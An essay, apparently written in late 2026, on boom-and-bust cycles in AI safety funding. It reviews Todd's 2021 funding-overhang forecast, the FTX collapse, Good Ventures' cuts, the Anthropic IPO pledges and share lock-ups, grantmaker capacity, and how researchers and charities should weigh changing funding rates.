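Slow responses can also overshoot. Economists call this a cobweb cycle and usually illustrate it with pig farming. Farmers breed more pigs when pork is expensive, the pigs all reach the market together, and the price collapses. Researchers who start training because their skills are scarce may likewise all finish at about the same time. Something similar happened faster in 2022, when people left jobs for work funded by the Future Fund, and the work lost its funding within months. One person looking back in 2026 guessed that perhaps hundreds of people had made hard-to-reverse career decisions that made sense only with FTX's money.

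### Todd's forecast, five years on

In July 2021 Todd expected the funding overhang to last at least five more years, and elsewhere in the same article he thought it likely to stay big for ten. He reasoned mostly from growth rates. By his estimate, committed money had grown 37 per cent a year since 2015, while the number of members had grown 10 to 20 per cent a year between 2018 and 2020. He also thought another donor able to give about $100 million a year would probably join soon, which would add about 40 per cent to the total.

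He expected the number of people to catch up with the money eventually, because only about a tenth of American graduates had heard of effective altruism. Increasing the membership tenfold looked easier than increasing the money tenfold, but he thought closing the gap could easily take 20 years.

The crash he had warned about in the same article came first, and by mid-2023 small AI safety projects were going unfunded for lack of money. For them, the overhang had lasted less than two of the five years. But by the end of the five years, in July 2026, people were again arguing that AI safety was short of grantmakers and projects, with a great deal of money on the way. The forecast therefore looks correct if checked only at the start and end of the period.

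Todd was probably wrong to treat the growth of money as a trend like the growth of membership. Most of the 37 per cent a year came from one or two years of rising prices for a few assets, and the average is a poor guide to what such prices will do next. He did consider an 80 per cent fall in FTX's value, but by his formula that would still have left $32.9 billion, an income of $658 million a year, and a surplus of $433 million after paying everyone. He could reasonably expect the overhang to survive such a fall. The actual losses were worse, because FTX lost everything and Meta's shares fell in the same year.

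### One donor changes its mind

Part of a field can also lose funding without any donor's fortune shrinking. In 2024 Good Ventures, the foundation behind Open Philanthropy, announced that it would stop funding several small causes, which together received less than 5 per cent of its yearly grants, and that by default it would not enter new ones in the near term. It still planned to increase its total giving. Berger apologised to the grantees for the surprise.

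The 5 per cent figure understates how much the cuts mattered in AI safety. In January 2025 Todd listed areas that Good Ventures had recently stopped funding, including many Republican-leaning think tanks, many think tanks outside the United States, research on whether digital minds could suffer, and organisations linked to the rationalist community, such as LessWrong and MIRI. He estimated that Good Ventures provided more than half of all philanthropic money for AI safety and about 80 per cent of many organisations' budgets. If such an organisation loses that support, its other donors have to give five times as much to keep it at the same size.

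Moskovitz said that grants also took attention and energy, which were scarcer for him than money. He did not want to keep defending work that did not convince him. Habryka complained that Open Philanthropy had discouraged his attempts to bring in other donors. Moskovitz accepted much of the responsibility, and recalled that when FTX arrived, the field seemed to be gaining a range of funders. The boom may therefore have delayed the search for new donors, who would have made the crash less painful.

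By October 2025 Good Ventures was again willing to consider work on digital minds and a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy. A student who began a doctorate on digital minds in early 2024 could have seen the main funder leave the field and become open to it again before finishing the degree.

Coefficient Giving's grants for technical AI safety rose from $40 million in 2024 to over $140 million in 2025. Julian Hazell, who works there, reported that the team had tripled in size over the same period and that the grants did about as much good per dollar as before. This is better evidence of a shortage of evaluators than anything from 2023, because if good projects had been the limit, extra staff should have found mostly weaker ones. However, the funder judged the quality of its own grants, and it may have been too early to tell how the new ones would turn out.

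Tyler John, a former Coefficient Giving grantmaker, similarly said he had regularly seen proposals that were plausibly good enough wait too long or get rejected, mainly because nobody had time to evaluate them properly. In November 2025, the team had only three grant investigators, each responsible for an average of about $47 million a year.

### Promised, saleable and granted

The much larger sums that people were discussing by then came from Anthropic, whose seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* put the combined pledges at $37.8 billion in March 2026, when investors valued the company at $380 billion. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* put them at $112 billion, based on the $83 a share at which Anthropic sold its shares in November.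 The Forbes estimates in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026), about $20 billion for each founder at that price, are consistent with this.

The pledges had tripled in value in eight months without anyone promising a larger share. They were worth about $150 billion at the opening price on 19 November and about $102 billion at the lowest price on 24 November, $75.61. The $48 billion difference is more than the $46.1 billion that Todd counted for the whole movement in 2021.

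The founders could spend very little of this. They sold about 23.65 million shares in the offering at $83 each, for just under $2 billion, less than 2 per cent of what they had pledged. Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* reports that they cannot sell most of their remaining stock for 365 days. The size of their gifts will therefore depend on the price from late 2027 onwards.

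Employees can sell sooner. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*, they may sell 10 per cent of their shares on the first day and another 35 per cent after the first quarterly results. After that, most must schedule each sale at least 30 days ahead, and many at least 60. Staff, directors and some other holders could sell up to 316 million shares on the first day, worth about $26 billion at the offer price, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*. Many employees can't give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

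| Source | Amount | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's founders | $112 billion at the offer price | Pledged, and mostly not yet saleable |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 5 per cent of the company, or about $75 billion at $1.5 trillion | Planned, in shares |
| OpenAI Foundation | 25.8 per cent of OpenAI, or about $220 billion at $850 billion | Owned, with no public market for the shares |
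| Coefficient Giving, technical AI safety | Over $140 million in 2025 | Granted |

*Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*, from the Swedish business site Dagens PS, notes that the founders' pledges are voluntary and revocable. It also cites a TechCrunch estimate that all giving linked to Anthropic could eventually reach $156 billion. The founders' pledges and the new fund alone total $187 billion in the table, so the estimate must use a lower share price or count the commitments differently.

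Its other figure, from the Financial Times, is easier to convert into yearly grants. More than 60 current and former Anthropic employees have promised at least 10 per cent of their income to charity. If 60 people each earned $1 million a year, 10 per cent of their income would come to $6 million a year for all causes. Promises to donate shares could be worth far more, especially because the company matches employees' gifts of shares.

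The donations on record by March 2026 were small by comparison, and partly political. Transformer, which gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, counted $401,250 in donations from the company's employees to the campaigns of four politicians. The company itself had given $20 million to a group that backs candidates who support AI safety regulation.

The OpenAI Foundation's stake is larger than the Anthropic founders' pledges and already belongs to a charity. But according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic targets mega-IPO before US Thanksgiving holiday* (2026), OpenAI has postponed its listing, which makes a large sale harder. The foundation also has interests outside AI, and has hired a former Coefficient Giving grantmaker to lead its life sciences work. Its $220 billion is therefore a poor guide to how much AI safety researchers will receive.

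It is also uncertain which causes Anthropic's donors will fund. Woo's *What the Anthropic IPO Could Mean for Shrimp Welfare* describes how charities for wild animals, among others, were preparing for a windfall. GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor households, spent months working out how to grow quickly.

### Whether the field could absorb it

Hazell estimated that only 30 to 60 people in the world do serious evaluation of AI safety grants. Several writers argued in 2026 that this group could not handle a windfall because its methods suit scarce funding. Its members know many applicants personally, read proposals closely and discuss them with friends. If the money grew tenfold, evaluators might copy one another's choices or favour polished applications from familiar kinds of organisation. The best researchers could lose much of their time to meetings with donors.

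jenn (2025), in *The funding conversation we left unfinished*, added a worry about motives. She thought the collapse of FTX had cut short the 2022 debate about free spending. One of the posts she quotes from that time describes online groups forming to game the application process for grants. Her readers raised a newer problem, which is that people who profit from AI companies would be paying for research on the dangers of AI.

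How much capacity the field needs depends on how much money arrives. If the founders gave away 3 per cent of their $112 billion each year, they would give about $3.4 billion. At Coefficient Giving's 2025 pace of $47 million per investigator, spending all of that on technical AI safety would take 72 more investigators, and spending a tenth of it would take seven. Adding 72 within a year or two looks unrealistic, but Coefficient Giving could add about seven by repeating its 2025 growth.

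One reply to the pessimists is that most of the shares are locked. The founders' shares are locked for 365 days, about as long as Coefficient Giving needed to triple its team, so grantmakers have some warning, which the Future Fund did not give them. Berger said in July 2026 that Coefficient Giving might "grow a lot", partly to spend faster, but that he saw plenty of room for other funders.

Other replies proposed ways to fund projects with fewer full-time evaluators. Specialists could each manage a small budget, much as the Future Fund's regrantors did. Funders could award prizes for finished work, which is easier to judge than plans, or let volunteers vote on projects. These methods spread the work among more people, but those people still need to know the field, and the Future Fund's regrantors had been slow to use their budgets.

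Some organisations would remain short of money even in a windfall. In the United States, private foundations face tight legal limits on funding lobbying, so advocacy groups rely on individual donors. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. METR could therefore be short of money despite a surplus of Anthropic money, even though it is one of the groups that many Anthropic donors would most like to support.

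The money might also arrive slowly or not at all. David Callahan, the editor of Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that very rich people tend to give modestly at first because they are busy, but he expected Anthropic's founders to keep their promises eventually. Another clawback is less likely, since Anthropic sells a real product and its employees earned their shares legitimately. If the share price fell by 80 per cent, the founders' pledges would still be worth $22 billion.

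### Researchers and what laboratories pay them

AI companies' staff numbers have grown much faster than the estimates for safety research. Anthropic had more than 800 employees in May 2025, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*, and 5,300 by November 2026, more than a sixfold increase in 18 months. A research field growing at 30 per cent a year would have grown by about half in that time.

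Most of Anthropic's employees are not safety researchers, so the comparison shows only how fast a rich employer can hire from a large pool of trained people. AI safety charities hire from a smaller pool. They may have enough beginners, given how many people applied to SERI MATS in 2023, but the mentors those beginners need take much longer to train.

Share prices also affect how much it costs to hire researchers. In May 2025 Anthropic offered to buy back up to $2 million of shares from each person who had worked there for at least two years. Someone on a charity's salary of $100,000 would need 20 years to earn that much. When Anthropic's shares rise, donors who hold them become richer, but the researchers they might fund elsewhere give up more by leaving Anthropic or not joining it. Part of the donors' gains could therefore go to paying the same researchers more.

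The effect could eventually reverse, because an employee who has sold enough shares can afford to take a badly paid job at a charity or work without a grant. Fortune (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has worried about whether the company can keep people who are committed to its mission when so much money is at stake. Candidates say interviewers have asked how they would feel if Anthropic gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares fell to zero, and one admitted he would be unhappy. If most employees feel the same, the share price strongly influences where they work.

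### Which date's rate to use

Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting biological threats, normally gives away half of his income. In December 2025 he considered giving more from his savings. He argued in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025) that donations would probably achieve a lot more in the next few months than in a few years, once Anthropic's employees started giving. He acknowledged that the company could fail, or that its staff might prefer other causes.

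His reasoning compares today's rate with a future one, which suits donors because they can delay giving. Suppose a donor could invest $100 for two years at 5 per cent a year, but expected a dollar to do half as much good by then. The resulting $110 would do only as much good as $55 today, so the donor should give now. In summer 2021 the same calculation would have favoured waiting, since by Todd's guesses a longtermist dollar was worth much more by early 2023.

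A researcher cannot save a year of work the way a funder can save money. Someone who starts three years of training today should care about the rate from the fourth year onwards, and today's rate matters only as evidence of what the later rate will be. Over a 20-year career she will probably see both surpluses and shortages, so some sort of average is a better guide than what grantmakers say when she applies.

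The simple average value of a researcher-year can mislead her, though. Suppose a researcher-year is equally likely to be worth $1 million or $300,000 when she is working, and her research would be equally useful in both cases. The average is $650,000, so research looks better than earning enough to donate $500,000 a year. But her donation would be worth half a researcher-year in the first case and 1.67 in the second, an average of 1.08, so donating is slightly better. The break-even donation is about $460,000. The simple average gives too little weight to the times when money is scarce and each dollar does the most good. If she could save her donations from the years of surplus and give them in the years of shortage, the break-even figure would be lower still.

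Few people face such a close choice. An engineer who could either donate $100,000 a year or do research worth $1 million a year should still choose research if the rate halves, and the two options become equal only if it falls tenfold. This fits Todd's rule of thumb that a twofold change seldom alters a decision, while a fivefold or tenfold change may. The rule works well for people with a strong preference or an obvious talent for one kind of work, but less well for the engineer who could donate $400,000, or for an applicant just above a funder's bar, who can lose a grant after a much smaller change.

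An organisation deciding how much to keep in reserve should mostly value the money at the rate it expects in a shortage, because that is when it will spend it. A year's salary costs the same in a good year or a bad one, but in a bad year it may keep together a team that would take several years to replace. An organisation gives up the least by building a reserve at the height of a boom, when donors are offering money for new projects, even though a reserve looks wasteful then.

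The reserve's value should not depend on the same prices as the donors' fortunes. In 2021, Todd similarly suggested that individual donors avoid assets that rose and fell with Facebook, FTX and cryptocurrencies. For an AI safety charity in late 2026, the equivalent would be to sell donated Anthropic shares as soon as the rules allow and keep the proceeds in cash or government bonds.
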